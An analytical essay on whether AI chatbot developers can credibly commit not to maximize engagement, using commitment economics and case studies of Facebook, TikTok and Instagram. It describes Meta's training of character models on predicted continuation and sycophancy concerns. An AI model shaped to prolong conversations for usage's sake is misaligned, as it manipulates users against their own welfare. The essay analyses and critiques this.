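# Can AI developers credibly promise not to maximize engagement?

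## What the promise means and what would make it believable

Engagement is how much people use a product. Firms measure it by the time users spend, the messages they send, the number of daily users and how often they return. Social media companies and game studios track these figures closely, as do developers of AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI. Maximizing engagement means training, selecting or designing a product to raise these measures, whether or not users are better off.

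Some AI developers have said that they do not maximize engagement. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a measure of success, and Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out advertising partly because ads would reward maximizing engagement. Yet these companies tend to earn more when people use their products more. Economists call a promise a credible commitment when outsiders have reason to believe it, because they would see a breach and the firm would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise. Whether a promise about engagement can meet that standard depends first on what it covers.

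### What firms count

Daily active users are the people who use a product on a given day. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Chatbot developers also measure conversations. *Sports Agent* (2026), a paper on a chatbot for sports data, counts questions per user, users active on at least three days, users who return exactly seven days after their first visit, and sessions with three or more questions. Between July and October 2026 the developers improved the system, and questions per user rose by 36% while seven-day retention reached 2.39 times its old level. A firm can make the same change look larger or smaller by choosing which measure to report.

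Even measuring minutes of use requires choices. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the mental-health chatbot Ash, counts at most 120 minutes per session because people leave apps open without using them.

The measures also tend to move together. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) compares longer and shorter sessions on a platform where people browse and save content. At all nine cut-offs tested, from 2 to 38 minutes, users came back sooner after the longer sessions. The data are observational, so keen users may simply stay longer and return sooner. Still, a firm that stops trying to increase time spent but keeps trying to increase return visits could well increase both.

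None of this settles whether users benefit. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), another paper on Ash, argues for retention because people have to return to a mental-health tool before it can help them. It also reports that heavier use of Ash is associated with larger improvements on a standard depression questionnaire. By contrast, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) finds that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Both findings are correlations, but they are enough to show that a long conversation can be a good sign or a bad one.

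### Why use pays

How much a firm gains from each measure depends on who pays it and for what.

| Measure | Paid by advertising | Paid by subscription | Paid by usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | More room for ads | No direct gain, though habit makes cancelling less likely | A gain if longer sessions use more billed work |
| Messages sent | More ad slots, and more clues to what the user might buy | A cost, since every answer takes computing; free users who hit a limit may upgrade | A direct gain, since the firm bills for the work |
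| Daily active users | A larger audience to sell | More people who might start paying | More people running up charges |
| Retention | Each return brings new ads | The main gain: people who keep coming back keep paying | Charges recur |

Flat-fee subscriptions provide the best commercial argument for believing a promise of restraint. Subscribers all pay the same, but one who chats all evening costs the firm more than one who gets an answer in two minutes and leaves. OpenAI relies on a version of this argument when it links real helpfulness to long subscriptions. But the argument only gives a firm reason to limit time and messages. A subscription firm still wants people to come back about as much as an advertising firm does.

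Businesses often pay for AI models by the amount of text the models read and write. Under this pricing, a developer earns more from a long answer than from a short one that would have done as well. However, business customers have a bill they can check, unlike most people chatting at home.

### Four places where engagement can enter

The training signal is one way a model could come to maximize engagement. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers refine it by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix of reward signals (correctness, helpfulness, safety, and whether users like the answer) whose relative weights shape the finished model. If one of those signals tracks continued use, the model learns to prolong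 use.

The fullest public account of this is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to raise engagement. No formula links the wording of a reply to a user's behaviour over the following week, so the team built stand-ins. One was a classifier, trained on real conversations, that predicts whether the user will continue within ten minutes of a reply. The team had models write several replies to the same message, scored them, and added the best one to the training data if its score passed a threshold. They kept two behavioural signals for this selection, the predicted chance of continuing and a predicted thumbs-up. Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were.

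Meta has a reasonable defence. In a product for entertainment and companionship, a user who keeps chatting probably enjoyed the last reply. The same process also cut the share of replies that violated instructions from 26.6% to 5.8%, and the team screened out superficial tricks such as extra length and emoji.

Engagement can also enter through the A/B test, an experiment that gives different versions of a product to random groups of users and compares their behaviour. Nie and colleagues typically gave the new model to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%, waited a week, and compared two numbers. Breadth is the share of periods in that week in which a user engaged at all, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. For each number they computed

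lift (%) = 100 × (average in the test group ÷ average in the control group − 1).

A version that drove casual users away entirely could raise depth, because only the heavy users would remain in the average. Breadth would fall in that case, so the two measures should be read together. Seven of the eight models launched after the public release showed a positive lift. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and, in another version, at least 18.2% in depth. The eighth model's replies did unusually well on the team's own reward model, winning 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had overfitted the reward model and capped the win rate at 65% for later versions.

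A company can truthfully say "we do not train for engagement" and still select for it when choosing what to release. A developer could keep engagement out of the training signal, build ten versions, and release whichever one people used longest. Repeating this over a few years would maximize engagement through selection. The Meta team used A/B tests to choose its training method, and switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because it produced better engagement. OpenAI lists usage patterns among the measures it examines in small-scale tests, along with user ratings and side-by-side preferences.

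Interface nudges, such as a follow-up question at the end of an answer, a suggested next prompt, or a notification the next morning, are a separate route to higher engagement. Defaults, the settings a user has without choosing anything, also matter. Meta's character model generates some unrequested images at moments when a picture might enrich the chat. Nudges can also discourage use. The break reminders that OpenAI introduced in 2025 are a welfare feature, meaning a product change that is presented as good for users and expected to reduce usage.

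Finally, the company's growth targets can push its products toward engagement even if it never trains a model to maximize it. A manager whose bonus depends on weekly users will tend to favour the version that users return to more often and the more insistent notification. Anthropic similarly expects advertising incentives to spread into revenue targets and product development over time.

A promise can cover one of these places and leave out the other three. It can also cover some measures of engagement and not others. OpenAI, for example, disclaims time spent but tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Technical wording can make a promise's scope harder to judge. The developers of Ash include retention in the composite score used in their training method, but *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* calls retention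 the composite's "sparse outcome, not its objective". That description may be accurate, but an outsider could still fairly say that the training signal includes engagement.

### Why a sincere promise may fail later

Even a sincere promise may not be enough, as the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In their simplest example, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams there. If people believed the announcement, they would stay away. But they can work out that once the houses are standing, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build the houses, and the government pays for the dams.

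In the two-period version of the argument, people make a decision x₁ in the first period, based partly on the policy π₂ they expect in the second. A government planning at the outset considers how π₂ affects x₁. By the second period, people have already made x₁, so the government no longer considers that effect and a different π₂ looks best, even though its goals have not changed. Kydland and Prescott say explicitly that their case for binding rules does not assume policymakers are "stupid or evil".

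An AI developer can end up in the same position. It promises restraint when it needs users, employees and the goodwill of legislators. Some years later, its users have habits and long chat histories, a rival is growing quickly, and a more engaging version has just done well in a test. By then, the developer has already gained most of what the promise could bring it. The comparison with a government is loose, since chatbot users can leave, and a firm that wants their trust next year has some reason to keep its word this year. The strength of that reason depends on whether anyone would notice a breach.

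The way to make a promise believable is to change one's own future incentives in advance. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to persuade the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so would prove nothing, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can see that a price of $16,001 would now cost the buyer $21,001, which is more than the house is worth to him. Schelling applied the same reasoning to promises. Corporations benefit from having a "right" to be sued, because without it nobody would lend to them or sign a contract with them.

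He also saw that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A commitment like this therefore holds only if the third party would refuse.

Oliver Williamson, who studied how firms make agreements hold, called such forfeits hostages in *Credible Commitments* (1983). His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), lists them with reputation, disclosure and auditing, and special procedures for settling disputes as supports for a promise. The lecture also gives an example of a promise with no such support. A company buys its supplier and promises that the supplier's managers will keep the profits of their own division. But the buyer now controls the accounts and can, within limits, set depreciation and internal prices to shrink those profits. A developer that promises restraint on engagement, and alone holds the usage data, has much the same freedom.

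A hostage for an AI developer might be $300 million lodged with an outside trustee, who would pay it to users if an auditor found a breach. A firm that intended to keep its promise would lose little by posting the money, while one that expected to break it would hesitate, so willingness to post the money is some evidence that a firm intends to keep its promise.

### Five tests

These arguments yield five questions to put to any promise about engagement.

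1. Is the promise precise? Schelling observed that visible loopholes weaken a commitment, and he favoured tying it to overt acts, even at the price of some arbitrary limits. "We do not optimize for engagement" names no measure and no place. "We will not use session length or predicted return as a reward in training or as a reason to release a model" is something a firm can be caught breaking.

2. Can outsiders see a breach? Rising use proves little. Nie and colleagues caution that model updates do not entirely explain the growth of their own product, and they had randomized comparisons that no outsider has. Past promises by AI companies are not encouraging here. Sixteen of them signed voluntary commitments to the White House, and according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), all but one of those commitments, the one on public reporting, lacked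 any means for the public to check what the companies had done.

3. Does a breach cost more than it gains? The cost includes fines, forfeited money, and users or employees who leave in disgust. The firm will discount all of it by the chance that nobody finds out.

4. Who can enforce it? An enforcer needs access to the facts, the power to impose the cost, and no reason to let the firm off. Williamson mentions Mesopotamian tablets from about 1750 BC on which the parties to treaties cursed themselves in case of breach, presumably because they could do no better. The penalties were terrible, but no court or official stood ready to impose them.

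5. How hard is it to repeal? Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that are slow to change, and suggested that new ones take effect only after two years. A company can edit a blog post in an afternoon. It can also carry out a rollback, which means removing or weakening a welfare feature after launch, with or without an announcement. A long notice period would at least give users time to leave.

### What a penalty has to cost: an invented example

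An imaginary firm earns $1 billion a year from advertising and has promised not to select models for engagement. Releasing a new version would raise use and revenue by 5%, or $50 million a year, but would break the promise. This example assumes that the extra use costs nothing to serve, that the firm keeps the $50 million even if it is caught, and that it cares only about the average outcome. If the chance of detection is 20%, a penalty F costs the firm 0.2 × F on average. To deter the breach, that average must exceed $50 million, so F must exceed $250 million. In general, the penalty must be larger than the gain divided by the chance of detection.

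| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $50 million |
| 50% | $100 million |
| 20% | $250 million |
| 10% | $500 million |
| 5% | $1 billion |
| 1% | $5 billion |

If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty has to exceed the firm's annual advertising revenue. Doubling the chance of detection halves the penalty needed, so disclosure and fines can partly substitute for each other.

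Deterrence depends on the chance that the firm actually pays. If auditors would notice the breach 40% of the time and a court would then convict half the time, that chance is again 20%. If the firm must also hand over its $50 million gain, the extra penalty needed falls from $250 million to $200 million. The penalty needed stays the same when the breach runs for several years, provided each year brings a fresh 20% chance of detection and detection ends the breach, because the expected gain and the expected penalty then grow in proportion. If the law capped fines at $100 million and the firm had nothing else to lose, the threat would deter it only when the chance of paying was above 50%.

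## Facebook's 2018 cut in time spent and its later reversals

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told users he was changing the News Feed to show more posts from friends and family and less professionally made content. The News Feed was the personalized scroll where people spent most of their time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, quote his forecast that time spent and "some measures of engagement" would fall as a result, though he said the remaining time would be more valuable. Facebook would owe no fine or forfeit if it did not follow through. The company, which has called itself Meta since 2021, made almost all its money from advertising, so it appeared to be giving up revenue voluntarily.

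### Fifty million hours a day

Facebook had already reduced time spent before its larger News Feed overhaul. When Facebook (2018) published its results for the last quarter of 2017, on January 31, Zuckerberg said that changes including showing fewer viral videos had cut time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day. That was about 5% of the total, according to an NPR report carried by the Boston broadcaster WGBH. With 1.4 billion daily users, these figures imply an average drop of a little over two minutes a day per user, from about 43 minutes to about 41. The whole cut came in the last months of 2017, so it does not measure the overhaul's effect.

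Facebook's shares fell more than 4% in after-hours trading but recovered within hours to be up 1.4%, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*. In *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, Huddleston (2018) credits the rebound to strong revenue and to executives' assurances that the changes would not hurt advertising. Revenue was $12.97 billion for the quarter and $40.65 billion for the year, each 47% higher than a year earlier. However, daily users in the United States and Canada fell for the first time, from 185 million to 184 million.

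Revenue could grow despite a 5% loss of time because advertisers were paying far more for each ad. Marketing Dive noted that the average price rose 43%, while the number of ads shown rose only 4%. Together, those increases imply growth of about 49%, close to the 48% that Facebook reported for advertising.

Zuckerberg wrote that time spent interacting with people was more profitable than time spent passively watching, because people tend to skip a viral video when an ad appears but will sit through an ad for something they care about. This is plausible, but the ad price figures can't confirm it, since prices also rise when more advertisers bid. If he was right, the cut was good business and Facebook had good reason to stick to it. But outsiders can learn little from such a cut about how a firm will behave when restraint would reduce its profits.

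### Comments and shares become the target

The overhaul gave the News Feed a new objective, which Facebook called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The ranking would reward posts that people responded to rather than posts they watched. Hagey and Horwitz, working from internal documents, report that a like was worth one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation was worth five, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the score according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

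Before those adjustments, a post with only 200 likes would score 200, while a post with ten likes and ten substantial comments would score 310. The scoring, as described, gives the same points whether the commenters are congratulating the author or arguing with each other.

Facebook made the change partly for users' well-being and partly because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and people were posting less about their own lives. Its data scientists never worked out what caused these declines, and managers feared that users might eventually leave altogether. An employee in an internal training video cited both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and the risk that people would abandon an app that was bad for them.

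The change worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had forecast, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Facebook kept its word about time spent while pursuing other measures of engagement harder than before.

Facebook's researchers soon found that publishers and political parties were posting angrier material to suit the new ranking. In an internal report from April 2019, two researchers relayed one Polish party's estimate that its posts had shifted from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Other researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained in an email to Facebook that his staff felt pressure either to make bad content or to underperform.

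Some of these witnesses had an interest in blaming the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that posts insults can use the algorithm as an excuse. The evidence from users is harder to dismiss. Facebook surveyed them repeatedly that summer, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. About 14 months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that divisive topics were doing well and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. Nieman Lab, which reported the analysis, cautioned that such content might have risen anyway.

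Facebook's defence is partly convincing. Its researchers found that people considered posts by close connections more meaningful and trustworthy, although the effects of rewarding comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization to some extent, and that the company had a team to find and reduce the damage.

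That team proposed weakening "downstream MSI", a part of the ranking that promoted a post if the algorithm predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that doing this for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then proposed extending it. According to her memo of April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had adopted MSI for the sake of well-being, which was also the purpose of Stepanov's proposal.

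### The weeks after the 2020 election

Facebook also gave news publishers a secret score for "news ecosystem quality", or NEQ, based on signals about the quality of their journalism. The score normally played a minor part in ranking. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that this changed after the US presidential election of November 3, 2020. As Donald Trump was calling the vote rigged, a team of employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims about it were going viral and proposed giving the score more weight. He agreed several days after the election, as part of a set of emergency plans the company called "break glass" measures.

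Large news organizations such as CNN and NPR became more visible, and highly partisan pages on both sides, such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, became less visible. The effect on the American right as a whole may have been small. Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, found that right-leaning pages kept their usual level of interactions in the 20 days after the election. Both accounts can be true, because Media Matters counted interactions across a large group of pages, while Facebook's employees described how many people saw particular pages.

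The week after the election, employees asked at a company meeting whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, told reporters soon afterwards that "there has never been a plan to make these permanent." John Hegeman, who ran the News Feed, said Facebook might undo the experiments but would learn from them. In December the company confirmed that it had lowered the score's weight again in the previous few days, according to a New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, called the earlier increase "a temporary change" to limit inaccurate claims about the election.

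Facebook therefore kept to its stated plan when it ended the emergency measure. Ending it was also defensible, because a secret ranking of news publishers gives one company a lot of power to exercise in ordinary times. Before the rollback, the civil rights leader Vanita Gupta argued against it, saying that the conditions that had prompted the emergency measures had not gone away. It is unclear whether Facebook acted to win back usage, because even the employees who wanted to keep the change did not know how it would affect time spent.

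An experiment that Facebook's engineers wrote up that same month gives better evidence about motive. They had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict the "bad" answers, and used it to push those posts down the feed. The first version made objectionable content less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. In its summary, the team described the results as good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and gave this as its reason for trying another approach. The second version demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more objectionable content in the feed than the first but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

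Osborne replied that the company never makes a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. That may be true, but the team itself gave lost sessions as its reason for setting aside the stronger version. Facebook weakened the feature before launch, so there was no visible rollback for outsiders to notice.

### Political content goes down and comes back

After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Zuckerberg told investors that users did not want "politics and fighting" to take over the service. Politics then fell from about 6% of what people viewed in their feeds to under 3%, according to documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained and Social Media Today summarized. The change was only partly a sacrifice, since Facebook also hoped that calmer feeds would get usage growing again.

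Usage did not grow after Facebook cut political content. Established news publishers lost more views than outlets that users trusted less, complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. The company gradually let some political content back in. Critics can point out that engagement was a consideration, but the cut had also made the mix of news worse, and many users seem to have missed the politics.

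In January 2025 Meta went further, announcing that it would loosen its approach to politics, gender and other social issues and end its US fact-checking programme. *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* (2025) argues that the algorithm changes were probably the most important part of the announcement and also the least clear.

According to the same essay, Facebook had permanently removed the reward for attracting comments and shares on certain topics. It began with civic and health information in spring 2020, and in August 2021 it announced it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits. At least part of this restraint therefore lasted more than four years with no law requiring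 it, although the essay leaves open whether Meta's new policy would undo it.

It probably helped that the change was narrow. Politics was a small share of what people saw, so changing how Facebook ranked it put little usage at risk. Facebook also didn't have to judge which publishers or opinions were good, which made the change easier to defend than the NEQ score.

### Time spent in 2025 and 2026

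Meta now reports rising time spent as good news. Zuckerberg credited better AI recommendations with raising time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025). On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said that recommendations had led to 5% more time on Facebook. Over the year to that quarter, time on Facebook and Instagram in the United States grew by double digits, and video time on Instagram grew by more than 30%.

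Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, reported on the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that time spent was still growing, with time on Instagram up by double digits on the year and video time on Facebook up 9%. She described reshares and time spent as "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". Facebook's own researchers had been warning seven years earlier about what reshares spread.

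Reversing a 5% cut takes an increase of about 5.3%, and Meta has reported single-year increases of that size on several measures. But these are growth rates, and without total hours, outsiders cannot tell whether or when time spent on Facebook returned to its 2017 level.

Meta can argue that none of this contradicts what it said in 2018. Zuckerberg said then that time spent "by itself" had never been the main driver of the business, and people may stay longer because the recommendations suit them better. Users of both apps can now adjust what they see by describing what they want. But the company's argument in 2018 was that passive viewing, particularly of video, was worse for people than contact with friends, and video from strangers is now a main source of growth. To reconcile the two, Meta would need evidence that watching video in 2026 leaves people better off than it did in 2017, which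 figures for time spent don't measure.

### How the episode does on the five tests

The table separates what Facebook said about time spent from what it later did. Much of the criticism of the company treats every reversal as a broken promise.

| Change | Stated duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer viral videos, late 2017 | None | Time fell about 5%; by 2025 Meta was reporting strong growth in video time |
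| MSI ranking, 2018 | None | Facebook weakened parts of it for civic, health and political content |
| More weight for NEQ scores, November 2020 | Temporary | Facebook lowered the weight in December 2020 |
| Less political content, 2021 | None | Facebook restored some of it, and Meta announced a looser approach in 2025 |
| No reward for comments and shares on some topics, from 2020 | None at the start | Still in place when Meta changed course in January 2025 |

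None of these changes clearly broke a promise, mainly because Facebook promised so little. In 2018 Zuckerberg predicted that time spent would fall, but he set no limit and no period, so Meta could return to pursuing time spent without withdrawing his statement. The 2021 announcement on political posts was better because it named the signals that would be given less weight, but it did not say how much less.

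Outsiders could check almost none of this. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook posts strong results* reports that Zuckerberg said in 2018 that Facebook does not normally share figures on time spent. He made an exception when the figure helped his case. Groups like NewsWhip and Media Matters could count public reactions, but they could not see the ranking weights or how many people saw a post. The public learned about the points system, the fixes that Zuckerberg limited and the lost sessions because employees talked or documents leaked, in some cases years later.

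Facebook also suffered little for going back on restraint. When it announced lower use, its shares fell until executives promised that revenue was safe. Its shares rose 10% on the day in July 2025 when Zuckerberg credited AI with increases in time spent, though strong earnings explain much of that rise. The pressure for restraint came from staff. In a November 2020 survey, about half of employees thought Facebook was good for the world, down from roughly three-quarters earlier that year, and fewer intended to stay. This hurts a company that competes for engineers, but it did not stop Facebook from ending the NEQ change.

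Employees also came closest to enforcing the promise, since they had the data and asked for the better feed to stay, but they had no power to insist. Zuckerberg approved the emergency measure and set the limits on the earlier fixes, so the person who had made the promise also decided what it required. No outside body could hold him to what he had said in 2018. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) mentions an $18 billion settlement with 48 states that came eight years later and concerned teenagers' mental health.

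Facebook could also easily reverse its changes. It raised the weight of the NEQ score within days of a staff presentation, lowered it again some weeks later, and confirmed the second change after making it. Users who preferred the calmer feed got no advance notice that would have let them object or leave before the change.

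## Optional time limits on TikTok and Instagram

Facebook cut usage and later let it grow again. TikTok has kept its daily time limit for teenagers for years, but according to documents quoted in a lawsuit, the limit hardly reduced how long they watched.

On March 1, 2023, TikTok's head of trust and safety, Cormac Keenan (2023), announced in *New features for teens and families on TikTok* that every account belonging to someone under 18 would get a default limit of 60 minutes a day.

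### How a teenager gets past the limit

When the hour is up, teenagers must enter a passcode to keep watching. Keenan said this requires "an active decision" to extend the time. Teenagers can also opt out of the limit. If they do and then spend more than 100 minutes on the app in a day, it prompts them to set their own limit. Parents who link their account to their child's can choose a different limit for each day of the week.

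The default time limit reaches teenagers who would never look for one in the settings, but after 60 minutes it only prompts them to choose whether to continue.

As evidence that such prompts work, Keenan said that an earlier prompt had increased the use of TikTok's screen-time tools by 234% in tests. Axios' *TikTok expanding time limits on app* (2023) objected that it would make more sense to report whether time on the app fell. A 234% increase can also be small in absolute terms. If 1% of teenagers had used the tools before, the share would rise to 3.3%.

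### What TikTok measured

In October 2024, after a joint investigation by 14 attorneys general, a group of states sued TikTok, alleging that it had designed the app to addict young people. The states had agreed to keep the company's documents confidential and blacked them out, but Kentucky Public Radio found that it could copy the hidden text from Kentucky's complaint. A judge then sealed the whole complaint. The public's knowledge of the documents therefore comes from journalists who read passages that Kentucky's lawyers had chosen to make their case.

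Kentucky alleges that TikTok tested the prompt and found that teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to the Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. That is a drop of 1.4%. TikTok allegedly measured the feature's success in three ways. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and none was a reduction in screen time. Zhu Wenjia, an executive, allegedly approved the prompt only on the condition that it had minimal impact on the company's "core metrics".

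Kentucky also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, to an average below about 98 minutes. If every teenager had stopped after an hour, the average would have fallen by at least 45%, to 60 minutes or less. If the allegation is true, TikTok would have reconsidered the limit long before most of its heavy users were keeping to it.

*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) quotes a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee described the goal as contributing to daily active users and retention. A time limit could serve that goal if it reassured parents who might otherwise have made their children delete the app.

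TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He also said that the company had introduced its default time limits voluntarily.

In TikTok's defense, Keenan had promised teenagers a decision, not a particular reduction, and he acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on how much screen time is too much. The average could also hide a benefit to a minority. If one teenager in 20 had cut their viewing by half an hour and the rest had changed nothing, the average would have fallen by the reported minute and a half. But if TikTok had cared about that minority, it would presumably have counted them as a success, and nothing reported from the documents suggests that it did. Allyn and colleagues also quote an internal document's statement that minors lack the "executive function to control their screen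 time". If TikTok believed this, it had little reason to expect much from a prompt that relies on their self-control.

TikTok's 60-minute default limit still applied to users aged 13 to 17 in February 2026 (Euronews, *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law, Commission says*, 2026). The European Commission had by then preliminarily found that TikTok's time tools are easy to dismiss and "introduce limited friction" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design breach Digital Services Act*). TikTok rejected the findings (Lexology Pro, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, 2026).

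### Instagram's hidden like counts

Instagram, which Meta owns, tested hiding a post's like count from everyone except the person who posted it. Instagram announced the test in April 2019, and its head, Adam Mosseri, said that November that the idea was to "depressurize Instagram", above all for young people, according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*.

By April 2021, the company planned to test letting each user choose whether to hide like counts instead of applying one setting to everyone, Abril (2021) reported in *Are you ‘frenvious’ on Instagram?*. On May 26, 2021, Instagram gave everyone the option to hide like counts but left them visible by default (Instagram, 2021). It said that hiding them was "beneficial for some, and annoying to others", partly because people use the counts to see what is popular.

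Mosseri told reporters that the change had affected people's feelings and their use of the app much less than the company had expected. Bloomberg News' *Instagram will let users hide likes. Follower counts are staying* also reported that the option had no big effect on usage in tests. Some people used Instagram more because they felt less pressure to perform, while others used it less because they found it harder to see what was trending.

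The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) gives a different account in its lawsuit against Meta. It alleges that the test, known internally as Project Daisy, produced a statistically significant reduction in how much users compared themselves with others, and that Meta's researchers recommended launching it in October 2020. Meta allegedly declined because the change interfered with aims such as time spent and long-term retention, and would have "non-trivial revenue impacts". One employee complained that Mosseri had "all but promised we'd do this".

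These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A statistically significant effect can be small, as Mosseri said this one was, and a small percentage loss can be a lot of money for a company of Meta's size. Massachusetts and Meta mainly disagree about whether the small effect or the lost revenue decided the matter. In 2021, Instagram cited the small effect and users' mixed reactions, not revenue.

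Massachusetts also quotes an internal document from August 2021 about the default setting for hiding like counts. Only 0.72% of users hid the counts when they had to turn the feature on themselves, while almost 50 times as many, 35%, left them hidden when it was on by default.

This comparison also partly supports Instagram. If 35% left the counts hidden, the other 65% turned them back on, so Mosseri was probably right that many people disliked the change. But he could have kept the counts hidden by default and let people choose to show them. Massachusetts alleges that employees recommended this, and that researchers had warned that an opt-in setting was "highly unlikely to be useful". Like counts were still visible by default in October 2023.

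### Instagram's shortest daily limit

Instagram had also offered a daily time limit since 2018. The app notified users when they reached their chosen limit but did not lock them out. The shortest option was originally 10 minutes, but in February 2022 the news site TechCrunch reported that it was now 30. The technology site 9to5Mac added that the redesigned menu listed the longer options first, starting from three hours.

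Instagram said it had changed its time limit options "to avoid sending people multiple notifications at the same time" (Vanian, 2022, *Instagram just made it harder to limit your time on the app*). Another tool, Take A Break, which Instagram launched in December 2021, shows full-screen reminders to leave the app at intervals as short as 10 minutes.

This explanation is partly reasonable, and a full-screen reminder is harder to miss than a notification. But the reminder appears after ten minutes in the app, whereas a ten-minute daily allowance covers use across the whole day. Vanian noted that Instagram did not seem to direct people who wanted a shorter daily limit to the new tool. He linked the change to Meta's recent announcement that Facebook had lost users for the first time, although he had no direct evidence of that motive. Neither he nor 9to5Mac gives a figure for the effect on usage.

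### A limit that people chose for themselves

Time limits can work much better than TikTok's did. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a randomized experiment conducted in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed an Android app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded their screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

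A randomly chosen 60% of participants could set a daily limit for each app on their phone. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could raise it on impulse. Phone Dashboard gave warnings five minutes and one minute before the limit and then closed the app. Some participants could give themselves more time immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and the rest could not get more time. The surveys encouraged participants to set limits that matched their own ideal screen time, but setting one was optional and unpaid.

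Over 12 weeks, people with access to the limits used the six apps 22 minutes (16%) less per day than those without. The difference was still 19 minutes in the last week, six weeks after the final survey. About 89% set a limit below their usual use at some point, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People with limits reported fewer signs of addiction, though their general well-being did not clearly improve.

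Use would have fallen by 53 minutes instead of 22 if people had always kept to their limits, but they often gave themselves more time. About 12 of the 22 minutes went to other apps on the same phone. A company that introduced an effective limit might therefore lose users' time to competitors if they did not do the same, which gives it another reason to prefer a weak limit.

Allcott and colleagues also estimated how much less people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems, meaning that they never used an app more than they would have chosen in advance. The estimate depends on how much using an app today increases later use. To measure this, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended and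 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

For every minute people cut while being paid, they used the apps about a third of a minute less in the next period (19 ÷ 56) and a fifth of a minute less in the one after (12 ÷ 56). If this carry-over keeps shrinking at the same rate, it adds up to about 0.9 minutes. By this rough calculation, a permanent cut of 22 minutes would grow to about 42 minutes in the long run. The economists' full model gives 48 minutes, or 31% of use.

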